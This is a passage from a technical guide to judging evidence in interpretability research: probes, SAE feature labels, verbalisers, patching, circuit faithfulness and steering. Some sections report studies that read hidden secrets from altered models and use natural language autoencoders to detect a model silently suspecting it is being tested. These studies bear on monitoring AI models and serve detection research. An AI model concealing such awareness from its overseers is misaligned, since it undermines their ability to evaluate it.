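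Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. A classifier then predicted sentiment from the features and their knockoffs. Each feature's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with large negative scores therefore estimates how many useless features have large positive scores.

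The rule selects every feature with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

Here t was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because 12/129 is about 0.093 and 13/129 exceeds 0.1.

Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. But the method limits the false share to 10% only on average over repeated studies, so the share in any one selection could be higher. Even that limit depends on knockoffs that accurately match the features' distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which fits SAE features poorly because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. The study used one random seed and reports the classifier's accuracy (77.4%) only on the sentences used to train it.

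Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, but this doesn't follow. A feature that carries relevant signal can still fail because the test was too weak or because another feature already supplies the same information.

Knockoffs and random networks guard against different errors. Knockoffs help remove features that match sentiment by chance. But selection with knockoffs would probably keep a feature for the word "dreadful" even in a random network, because that feature does predict sentiment. So a researcher who claims that training produced the selected features would have to run the same selection on random networks too.

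## Evidence from reading activations: probes, feature labels and verbalisers

When a probe scores higher on a trained network than on any of twenty random networks, training has probably put something into the activations that the probe can read, but it may not be what the researcher thinks it is. A probe for plural subjects may have learned a list of nouns, and a feature labelled "plural subject" may respond to every plural noun. Probes, feature labels and verbalisers all read activations without changing them, so at best they support the weakest of the four claims about the lamps, that the information is there. Each method needs its own tests to support even that claim.

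### Probes and control tasks

A probe has its own weights, sometimes a million or more if it is a small network. That is enough to memorise the nouns in its training sentences and the correct label for each, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than how the model represents grammatical number.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise. In a *control task*, the researcher keeps the activations but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. For the lamps, a coin toss would assign each noun to group A or group B for every sentence it appears in. "Lamps" might be in A, and "lamp" and "keys" in B. The model can't have learned these groups, so the probe can only get them right by recognising each noun and memorising its group. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy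 on the control task.

Suppose a large probe is 95% accurate on grammatical number and 88% accurate on the control task, while a simple probe scores 92% and 60%. Guessing would score 50% on either task. The large probe's selectivity is only 7 points because it can memorise an arbitrary fact about most nouns, which could explain nearly all of its 95%. The simple probe's selectivity is 32 points. Its 92% is the better evidence because memorising gets it only 10 points above guessing, and the rest of its accuracy probably comes from a difference between singular and plural that holds across many nouns.

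Measuring a probe's selectivity can change a study's conclusion. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second layer. But the second-layer probes were much more selective, so it isn't clear which layer represents parts of speech better.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) object to limiting the probe at all. They argue that researchers measuring how much information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one underestimates the amount. They also point out that activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. But a powerful enough probe could work out the grammar from activations that merely record the words. Researchers usually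 want to know whether the information is in a form that later layers could easily use, and limiting the probe makes sense for that question. A paper should therefore report the type of probe and the amount of training data along with accuracy and selectivity.

Low selectivity doesn't show that the information is missing. The large probe may be reading grammatical number from the activations, even though it could also have memorised the nouns. Testing it on nouns absent from its training data would help to settle this.

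New sentences from the same source may still contain the same coincidental patterns. If every plural subject in the data ends in "s" and no singular one does, a probe that detects only the final "s" will get a perfect score, so the researcher should also test it on words like "children" and "bus". Lee and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active on all of them could represent either property. Only a shifted test set, with female doctors or men who aren't doctors, can show which one it represents.

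The same problem could affect a probe for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. If all the tests in the probe's training data were multiple-choice questions, it may have learned to detect that format instead. To check, the researcher would need multiple-choice questions from real users and tests that look like ordinary conversations.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can pass all these tests and still read information that does not affect the model's behaviour. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2021) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could read linguistic properties from these models even when those properties did not help with the task. Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors. In artificial tasks, probes read properties well above chance even when the properties varied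 at random in the training data.

*Amnesic probing*, from Elazar and colleagues (2021), tests whether the model uses the information by removing it. The researcher trains a linear probe, whose weights form a direction w, and takes that direction out of every activation h:

new h = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1). Then w·h = 10 and w·w = 25, so the new activation is (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). This edit makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every activation, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. A new probe may still detect number along another direction, so the researcher repeats the procedure until new linear probes do no better than chance. The researcher then runs the rest of the model on the altered activations and measures how much its predictions change.

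Removing many directions from a model's activations will do some damage whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions and compared the effects. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property didn't predict how much the model depended on that property.

Removal tests are also hard to interpret. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar et al., 2022) showed that a probe is likely to rely partly on features that merely correlate with the property. Removing the probe's direction also removes those features, so a change in the verb might come from losing something other than number. If the verb doesn't change, number may survive in a form that linear probes can't detect, or the model may recover it from the word "lamps".

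### What a feature label has to predict

Researchers usually test a feature's label much as Heap and colleagues did, by having a language model use the label to predict where the feature is active in new text. For these predictions, *precision* is the share of predicted activations that occur, and *recall* is the share of actual activations that the model predicted.

A label with very low precision can still score well on a common version of the test. Suppose 100,000 words of new text include 5,000 plural nouns, and the feature is active only on the 1,000 that are subjects of their sentences. The label "plural nouns" has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 20%. If the test uses 100 words on which the feature is active and 100 random words on which it isn't, only about four of the random words will be plural nouns, so the label gets about 196 of the 200 right, or 98%. If the inactive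 words are all plural nouns, its accuracy drops to 50%.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for feature labels. They consider the evidence weak if a label rests only on selected examples, and moderate if the label correctly predicts where the feature is and isn't active in unseen text. For stronger evidence, they want the label to be tested on difficult near misses and to distinguish the feature from similar ones.

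Testing labels for rare features requires deliberate sampling. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of all tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens will usually contain no token on which the feature is active, so a label that never predicts activity will usually score 100%.

Average scores across a dictionary can also mislead because they count every feature equally. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. Zhang and Wang found that the features with the largest share of the activation were harder to interpret than the others. A good average can therefore hide poor labels on the features that matter most to an analysis.

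### Absorption

Some failures result from how an SAE is trained. Let p be a direction for "plural" and l a direction for "lamps". The SAE can reconstruct the activation on "lamps" as p + l, using two features. But if the direction of the "lamps" feature becomes p + l, that feature alone gives an equally accurate reconstruction. SAE training favours this solution because it uses fewer active features. The general "plural" feature is then inactive on "lamps" but still active on "keys".

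In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a feature for words starting with S that wasn't active on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" had taken its place. They named this *feature absorption*. An inactive feature therefore doesn't show that the information is absent, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn. A researcher who used a "plural" feature as a detector would miss "lamps" if a more specific feature had taken its place, although a probe on the same activations might correctly identify the word as plural. To check for absorption, the researcher can look at words that fit the label but don't activate the feature, and see whether another active feature points partly in the same direction.

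### A label that changes with the text

A label can also be accurate on one dataset and wrong on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly seemed to share a simple theme in one dataset but a different theme in another. The same happened with directions that combined several neurons. They explain that any one dataset contains only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction doesn't represent what they share.

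They recommend testing on several datasets. For the lamps, a researcher could write the label from examples in news stories and then measure its precision and recall on fiction, code and conversations. The text used to find a feature matters for SAEs too. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that researchers found in chat data but did not carry over to web text.

### One label for many features

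An accurate label may still fit more than one feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They had labelled 101 features across 18 layers "plural nouns". In some of their notes they drew finer distinctions, such as plural nouns in algebra or in scientific writing, but they left these out of the labels.

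Lamsiyah and colleagues describe this work as testing whether a description also fits "unrelated features". McCann counted distinct features, many of which are probably related. A model may well record grammatical number in several layers, and two models may both record it, so we would expect some shared labels. More than half of the repeated labels covered features in more than one layer. The sample also leans heavily towards grammar, and nearly all of its 15 most common labels concern number or gender. The 82.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often features in a whole dictionary share labels.

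McCann expects machine-written labels to be worse but didn't test any. *SAEExplainer* (2026) avoids mixing layers by comparing 2,000 features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It reports that the machine-written labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, tended to be broad even for features whose directions were far apart.

McCann proposes a *discrimination score*, which would test a feature's label against the other features most often active on the same text. For each of these other features, the researcher finds one text that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only the other. A judge then uses the label to say which text is more likely to activate the labelled feature. A label that fits both texts equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. McCann hasn't run this test either, but it addresses the problem more directly than his simpler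 proposal, which divides a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share the label. That would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101, largely because of features in other layers or in another model.

A good label score also doesn't show how the feature affects the output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by label score and by how well their features steered the model. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs of SAEs, against 50% by chance. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that changed the model's next-word predictions most, the correlation roughly disappeared.

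### Could the verbaliser have guessed from the prompt?

A verbaliser's answer needs no separate label, but its fluency makes it hard to tell whether the verbaliser read number directly from the activations or reconstructed the sentence and inferred number from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound.

The basic check on a verbaliser is to ask a similar model the same question, giving it the text but not the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used this check on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbaliser and the ordinary model given only the text both answered 64% correctly on average. With Ministral 8B, the verbaliser scored 61% and the text-only model 68%. Li and colleagues also trained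 a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. An ordinary Llama given only the reconstructed text also averaged 64%.

The verbaliser's answers may still have described the activations accurately, but these questions couldn't show that it had extracted any information from the activations beyond what the text provided.

A verbaliser may also answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. To test this, Li and colleagues taught the target model (the one whose activations the verbaliser reads) facts about invented people. When the facts matched what a person's name suggested, the verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the people, and was zero with wholly invented names and facts. The failures alone don't prove that the verbaliser ignored the activations, because the facts may not have been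 present in the layers it read.

In a more informative experiment, Li and colleagues trained both the target model and the verbaliser on the invented facts. The verbaliser then answered about 24% of questions correctly across six attributes. When only the verbaliser had been trained on the facts, it answered about 27% correctly, so training the target on them made no visible difference to the score.

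### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Tests of newer verbalisers have been harder. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. They then applied these oracles to altered versions of the target models that held secrets, including twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The prompts didn't contain the word, and the oracle had never trained on activations from the altered models, so it could not easily have got the answer from the prompt or its own knowledge.

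The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On a task with hidden instructions it scored 59%, against 52%. These results are much better evidence that a verbaliser can read something from activations, but no single answer is reliable, since the oracle was wrong about the secret word four times in five. Methods that only prompt the model, such as by having it continue the phrase "The secret is", did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. A paper should include such methods in the comparison, because a secret missing from the prompt may still be easy to get out of the model by prompting it.

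An activation oracle needs a question, which may suggest an answer. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbaliser to turn an activation into a description and a second model, the reconstructor, to turn the description back into an activation. Training gives a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. Their NLAs recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

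Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description explains anything, because a copy of the input text could also help the reconstructor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the describing model and the reconstructor both begin by training on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes saw verbatim quotes from the text in the descriptions, but the descriptions are too short to copy a long input in full.

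Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways:

- They looked for information that they knew the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. The descriptions recovered more of it as training went on. But a model with the full text would probably have scored highly too, as they acknowledge, so this compares one NLA with another and doesn't show that NLAs reveal anything extra.
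- They reworded, reordered and translated the descriptions. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the two models probably weren't passing information through a hidden code.
- They edited a description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" (and the related words) in a description of a half-written poem changed the planned rhyme about half the time, which is evidence that the description had captured something the model uses.

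The descriptions also contain many false statements. General themes were more often right than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several positions in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. These patterns may not hold for claims about what a model believes or intends.

That matters for their most important use of NLAs, detecting whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested without saying so. They checked 50 positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any one description mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never voiced a suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 2 in 50, or 4%, which they treat as the noise level. With so few sessions, the true rate could be as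 high as about 14%. Both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected the topic.

Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. This fits their interpretation, but a verbaliser that only reconstructed the text would give the same result, because the text had changed. Their steering experiment avoids this problem because it left the prompts unchanged and altered the activations instead. The rate rose when they added a direction for "being tested" and fell when they subtracted it. So the verbaliser responds to this direction when researchers add it. It is harder to say whether the verbaliser was right about what the model believed in the original transcripts.

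Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared NLA descriptions with the text more directly. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions therefore brought out information that the model couldn't report from the text when asked. But that information was also in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better with the text than Qwen3-8B did. The verbaliser had also had extra training, which may explain some of the descriptions' advantage. A researcher could find out how much by giving a copy of Qwen3-8B comparable training on text alone.

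The descriptions were less helpful for judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Scores on this question stopped improving early in training. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In Bazzani and Mossing's own tests, scores on the period of a book fell later in training while reconstruction kept improving, so reconstruction accuracy can't replace these tests.

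The table gives the minimum tests for each method, in addition to the comparison with random networks where training is part of the claim.

| Method | What a success supports | Minimum test | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier of this type can read the property from these activations | Control task, unseen words and a shifted dataset | The probe memorises words or detects a coincidence in the data |
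| Probe with removal | The model's output depends on the removed directions | Retrain a probe after removal, and compare with removing as many random directions | Removal also takes out related information, or the model recovers the property elsewhere |
| SAE feature label | The label predicts when the feature is active on text of the kinds tested | Precision and recall on unseen text from several sources, with near misses and neighbouring features | The label is too broad, fits only one dataset or hides absorbed cases |
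| Verbaliser | The description contains information from the activations that the text-only model couldn't supply | A similar model with only the text, and facts that only the target model knows | The verbaliser reconstructs the prompt or uses its own knowledge |

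## Evidence from changing activations: ablation, patching, circuits and steering

Ablation, patching and steering change the activations, so they can support stronger claims about those activations than probes or verbalisers can. But the researcher is then studying an altered network, which may do things the original never does.

### Scoring a patch

In the patching example, a head's output from "The lamp beside the door" moved the score for "The lamps beside the door" from +3 to −2. The usual patching score divides this change by the full difference between the two sentences:

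patching score = (original score − patched score) / (original score − score of the other sentence)

Here the score is (3 − (−2)) / (3 − (−3)) = 5/6, or 0.83. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the model now chooses its verb as if it had been given the other sentence.

Some papers use a different denominator. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) divides by the original score alone, which would give the same patch a score of 5/3, or 167%. On that scale, 100% means that the model no longer prefers either answer, which would be 50% on the first scale. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the formula.

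A patch can also have a respectable score without changing which verb is more likely in any sentence. If it moves every sentence from +3 to +0.5, the patching score is 0.42, but the model still gives "are" the higher probability every time. It helps to also report how often the more likely verb changes, which researchers call interchange accuracy.

### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

Claims about circuits combine three properties that need separate tests. A circuit is *necessary* if ablating it removes the behaviour, *sufficient* if ablating everything else preserves the behaviour, and *minimal* if removing any one of its components makes it perform worse.

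A circuit can have one of these properties without the others. The whole network is sufficient for everything it does, so we learn little from a circuit's sufficiency unless the circuit is also reasonably small. If two groups of attention heads can each carry the subject's number to the verb on their own, each group is sufficient without being necessary.

Tests of sufficiency also vary in strictness. In a looser test, a researcher could run the model on "The lamp beside the door", copy in the circuit's activations from "The lamps beside the door", and see whether the verb becomes "are". But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the copied information can then travel through parts of the model outside the circuit. A stricter test blocks those routes by ablating everything outside the circuit.

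The result of the stricter test is usually a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full score − fully ablated score)

The full score comes from the intact model, the circuit score from the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and the fully ablated score from the model with the circuit ablated too. Subtracting the fully ablated score matters because even a fully ablated model may favour one verb, and that preference doesn't come from the circuit.

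Suppose the intact model's average score is 3.0. When the researcher ablates components by replacing their activations with averages, the circuit scores 2.7 and the fully ablated model 0.5. Faithfulness is (2.7 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.88. When the researcher sets the activations to zero instead, the circuit scores 1.4 and the fully ablated model 0.2, so faithfulness is (1.4 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.43. Only the ablation method differs, but most readers would call the first result a success and the second a failure.

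### The circuit for indirect object identification

These numbers are made up, but something similar happened to the best-known circuit in a language model. In *indirect object identification*, or IOI, the model has to predict who receives something. For example, the next word after "When Anna and Paul sat down to eat, Paul passed the salt to" should be "Anna". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses for this task. Some of the heads detect which name occurs twice, and their output causes later heads, called "name movers", to copy the other name.

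Wang's team tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of heads outside it with averages from similar sentences that mention three different people. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. (This is a simple ratio, without the subtraction in the formula above.)

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other choices that seem just as reasonable:

- Ablating the connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score. Wang's team had specified the circuit as a set of connections, so this is arguably the fairer test. But when it also kept to the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%.
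- Ablating at every word position lowered the score.
- Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of averages, gave lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.
- Computing the averages from more sentences raised the score.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does, so it is no better than a score of 100%. Some of the components the circuit leaves out must normally push the output away from the right name.

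The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after the circuit's score is converted to a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model scores 1 and 5 on two sentences, and the circuit scores 2 and 4. Averaging first gives 3/3, or 100%. Taking the percentages first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang's team averaged first, while Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by taking the percentages first.

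Scores also varied a lot around these averages. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's preference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A paper should report this spread, especially if it claims to explain how the model handles a particular sentence.

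Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what a faithfulness score measures, though they don't conclude that such scores are useless. Replacing activations with their averages preserves whatever is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that a name comes next. Replacing them with zeros removes this information too, so a circuit that passes the zero-ablation test must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

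They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they could work out its correct circuit. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its activation with one from another input does no harm, because the positions are the same in both inputs. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement. An earlier study had scored three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation answer, although the methods themselves used replacement, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When they were scored against the replacement answer, and two of them were adapted to work on connections, all three were perfect.

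A paper should therefore say which ablation it used and why that ablation fits the claim. Running a second ablation shows how much the score depends on this choice. Researchers have since rerun circuit analyses over many more combinations of such choices.

A faithfulness score also has no natural threshold for passing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) addressed this with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. It applied the tests to six circuits from earlier papers. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

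In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (ICML 2025), Palumbo and colleagues proposed a set of axioms that require an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its final output. They tried the axioms on a well-known earlier study and on a transformer trained to solve a type of logic puzzle. Checking the steps is useful because an explanation of subject-verb agreement, for example, could predict the right verb and still be wrong about how the model finds the subject.

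### When other components take over

Ablating a component can have little effect even when the component is important. Suppose head A normally carries the subject's number to the verb, and head B does so only when A fails. Ablating A lowers the score only from 3.0 to 2.6, because B takes over. Ablating B changes nothing, because A still works. A researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, but ablating both might lower the score to 0.2.

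This happens in real models. Wang's team found "backup name movers" in GPT-2 Small, heads that act somewhat like the name movers. Makelov and colleagues also cite 2023 work in which normally dormant components became active after researchers ablated another component.

A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. Ablating components in groups can reveal a backup. So can recording what later components do after the ablation, since a head that suddenly becomes active is a likely replacement. Compensation also affects claims about whether a circuit is necessary, because the unaltered model may use the circuit even if it can choose the right verb without it.

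### When a patch opens a dormant route

The opposite error is also possible, where a patch works through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when researchers patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone:

new h = h + (p′ − p)v

Here v is a unit vector, p is the component of the activation h along v, and p′ is the same component in the other run.

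Their simplest example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The third number carries the input to the output. The first is *disconnected* because it can't affect the output. The second is *dormant* because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

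Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two hidden numbers equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first number and by 0 in the second. The patch splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has worked perfectly, because the output now matches the run on 5, but it did not change the third number, which carries the input.

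Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They looked for a direction that records which of the two names in an IOI sentence comes first, using *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched in one MLP layer, which Wang's team had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream just after it. They then tested the directions on sentences with new names and templates. The table gives the results on their scale, where 100% means no remaining preference between the names.

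| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the original preference. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the method fails the null-baseline test here.

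In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that genuine directions often have a disconnected part too, because activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores. In the toy network, the direction for the third number has one. Removing that part makes patching from 5 into 1 give 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the number that actually carries the input.

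That figure depends on the length of the direction used for patching. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length one, and rescaling the shortened direction to that length brings the output back to 5. But the rescaled version of the illusory direction also gives 5, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The test can't separate the two directions in this network, so the objection holds there. Makelov and colleagues also call the distinction artificial in the toy example. In GPT-2, the test did separate the two learned directions.

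Wu and colleagues also think there was little to explain in the MLP layer. Patching along its direction flipped the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, far below the rates their own studies often reach, and they take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a percentage based on the size of the preference can mislead. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of a tiny preference is gone but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three with an effect this large would together change the answer.

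The second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is easier to criticise because Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues say, such a direction may only make the model return the other fact's answer.

The two teams agree about most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found flips of about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. They traced the information to that layer's attention heads. No single head was enough to flip the answer, which is another reason to test components in groups. The teams disagree mainly about what the MLP result means. A layer could contain two routes that normally cancel out, in which case the patch would have revealed a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect such directions in many layers. Either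 way, a patch that works along one direction but not for the whole component doesn't show that the component normally performs that function.

### When the mapping does the work

Researchers also use distributed alignment search for *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In the lamps example, the algorithm might first decide whether the subject is plural and then choose the verb. Researchers learn an *alignment map*, which transforms the activations so that some of the new numbers stand for the result of the first step. They then swap those numbers between two sentences, reverse the transformation, and check whether the model chooses the verb that the algorithm predicts.

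Most studies allow only linear maps, which here amount to rotating the axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this limit. They proved that some map will fit any algorithm for the task perfectly if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs form a countable list, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
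- Every output can still be reached from every layer.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

This works because of the second and third conditions. If each input has its own activation, an unlimited map can in effect identify the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and return an activation that produces the required output, so the result doesn't depend on the method the network uses.

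Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models, using the IOI task and an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. The maps were 100% accurate on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own performance did, and came close to perfect only after full training.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The IOI maps did work on sentences outside their training data, but in a simpler task one of three algorithms stayed near 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues think their most flexible map was still too small for that algorithm.

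The problem resembles the one with large probes, which can memorise the answers instead of reading them from the activations. Restricting the map to a linear one helps, but this assumes that the model stores the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this assumption. It notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained on artificial tasks do. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear maps imitate the variable the researcher is looking for by linking causally unrelated features, for example by making the subject's gender control the verb's number.

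High accuracy therefore means more if the map is simple, works on new inputs, and does much worse on a network with random weights. Testing an algorithm that the researcher believes is wrong also helps. If it fits equally well, the result doesn't favour the one they believe is right.

### Steering at one strength and at many

Adding almost any direction to a model's activations will change its output if the added vector is large enough. A researcher who claims that a direction controls plural verbs should compare it with random directions of the same length, to see how much of the effect is due to size alone. The researcher should also test a range of strengths, because the effect at one strength may disappear or reverse at another.

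Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) combined these controls in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They steered with single SAE features, sets of three features, and random directions, each at several strengths. Most of their results come from Qwen3-1.7B, with repeats on Gemma-2-2B and, for the random directions, Llama-3.1-8B.

They first found that a feature's effect can change with steering strength. Without steering, Qwen used disclaimers, such as saying that it is an AI without feelings, in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. Adding a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", which should presumably make disclaimers more common, lowered the rate to 34.4% at medium strength and to zero at high strength, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. But only 12 of the 96 answers at medium strength were free of obvious repetition, compared with 89 without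 steering. A standard check for broken text found no problem.

A Gemma feature with a similar label gave a cleaner result. When the researchers subtracted it at medium strength, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, and nearly 90% of the text was intact. The label therefore doesn't fully describe what the direction can do, though it may still describe when the feature is active in ordinary text. A planned search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent switch, but this doesn't show that switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its style.

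Second, subtracting any one of three Qwen features left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but subtracting all three at the same setting produced text laid out like a recipe, with codes such as "Vc. 100+" where the ingredients should be. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that each feature can stand in for the others, which is another instance of compensation. The comparison isn't quite equal, because subtracting all three features changes the activations about twice as much as subtracting one.

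The third finding comes from a fairer comparison, in which all the pushes distorted the activations by about the same amount. The placeholder codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features, 1 of 90 with a single feature, and 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The random directions still reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third, so they differed from the features in the kind of damage they did.

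Seven outputs are not many, and we would expect the detector to find more codes with the three features because it looks for the sort of codes they produced. The Gemma result is more convincing because it counts any badly broken text. Three features broke 58% of answers to ordinary requests, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size.

### A control that changed the conclusion

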